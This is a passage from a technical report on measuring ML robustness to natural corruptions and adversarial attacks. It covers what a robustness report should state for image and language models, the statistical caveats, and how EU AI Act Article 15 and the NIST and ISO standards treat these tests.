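with an upper limit of 1. The lower value assumes that the service matched the key on every invalid text, and the higher one that it never did. If m is 86% and v is 95%, the true accuracy is between 85.3% and 90.5%. If the service got 92% of the original reviews right, rewriting probably did some harm, but perhaps as little as 1.5 points. A sample of 100 texts also leaves a margin of about 4 points on v, so a drop this small needs a larger check.

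The paraphrase search doesn't need this correction, because people check each failure. Its result is a count, such as "valid paraphrases changed the answer for 31 of 200 reviews". Trying more paraphrases could only raise the count, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary customers' wording causes errors.

### What a report has to state

Readers can't interpret a robustness score without knowing how the tester got it. The table lists the information they need for each of the two plans.

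| Item | Image classifier | Language service |
|---|---|---|
| Changes tested | 15 corruptions applied in memory, 775 rotations and shifts | Six kinds of rewrite, with program versions and random seeds |
| Strength | Five levels, L∞ budget of 4/255 | Share of words changed, or semantic distance with the name of the model that measured it |
| Validity | Three people, 20 images per cell | Three people, 100 texts per version, doing the original task |
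| Scores | Clean accuracy and every cell, with margins of error | Accuracy on each version and on its originals, with margins of error |
| Search | Loss, steps, step size, restarts, further attacks tried | Number of paraphrases and the rule for choosing among them |
| Access | Weights and gradients | Labels only, with the dates of the queries |
| Claims not supported | Accuracy in real fog, or against larger budgets | Safety against an opponent with more queries, or after an update |

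A good summary of one result might read: "The classifier got 48% of 5,000 photographs right under 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255 (margin of error 1.4 points). Stronger attacks may lower this figure." Shortening this to "48% robust" would leave out the budget and the attack, and results can depend heavily on the attack. DINOv2, for example, scored 15.3% under one attack and 0.0% under another.

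Testers should also report how many comparisons they made. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with one that first predicts nameable features, using the same pictures for both. On the bird data, the second classifier changed its answer more often at every strength they tried. Someone who reported each comparison on its own could have claimed several differences, but only one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

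The two kinds of test shouldn't be combined into a single score. A model with 70% accuracy in fog and 10% under attack averages 40%, which isn't its accuracy in either condition. Taking the worst result for each image makes sense only across changes that the same attacker could make.

### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both kinds of robustness for high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. A program that screens job applications is high-risk, but a similar one that sorts restaurant reviews probably isn't. The article's requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

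Article 15 of the EU AI Act separates the two kinds of test roughly by whether there is an attacker. Its fourth paragraph, reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which include fog and typing errors. The article covers attacks under cybersecurity and requires providers to take measures "where appropriate" against inputs designed to make the model fail, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary makes the same division.

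In practice, a provider would need evidence of both robustness under difficult or imperfect conditions and cybersecurity. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the test reports for each separately. A test on rotated images could belong to either category, depending on whether the rotation represents a loose camera mount or an attack, so the provider should label each result with the situation it represents.

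Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. It doesn't specify a corruption, norm, budget or passing score. A provider therefore can't cite an ImageNet-C or AutoAttack score as proof of compliance, and has to explain why the changes it tested, and their strengths, suit the product.

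The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, classifies deliberate attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It helps testers describe an attacker, but not choose the severity of corruptions such as fog. The ISO/IEC 24029 series, international documents on the robustness of neural networks, groups methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. This separates measurements from proofs, but testers who follow it still have to state whether anyone searched for inputs that make the model fail.
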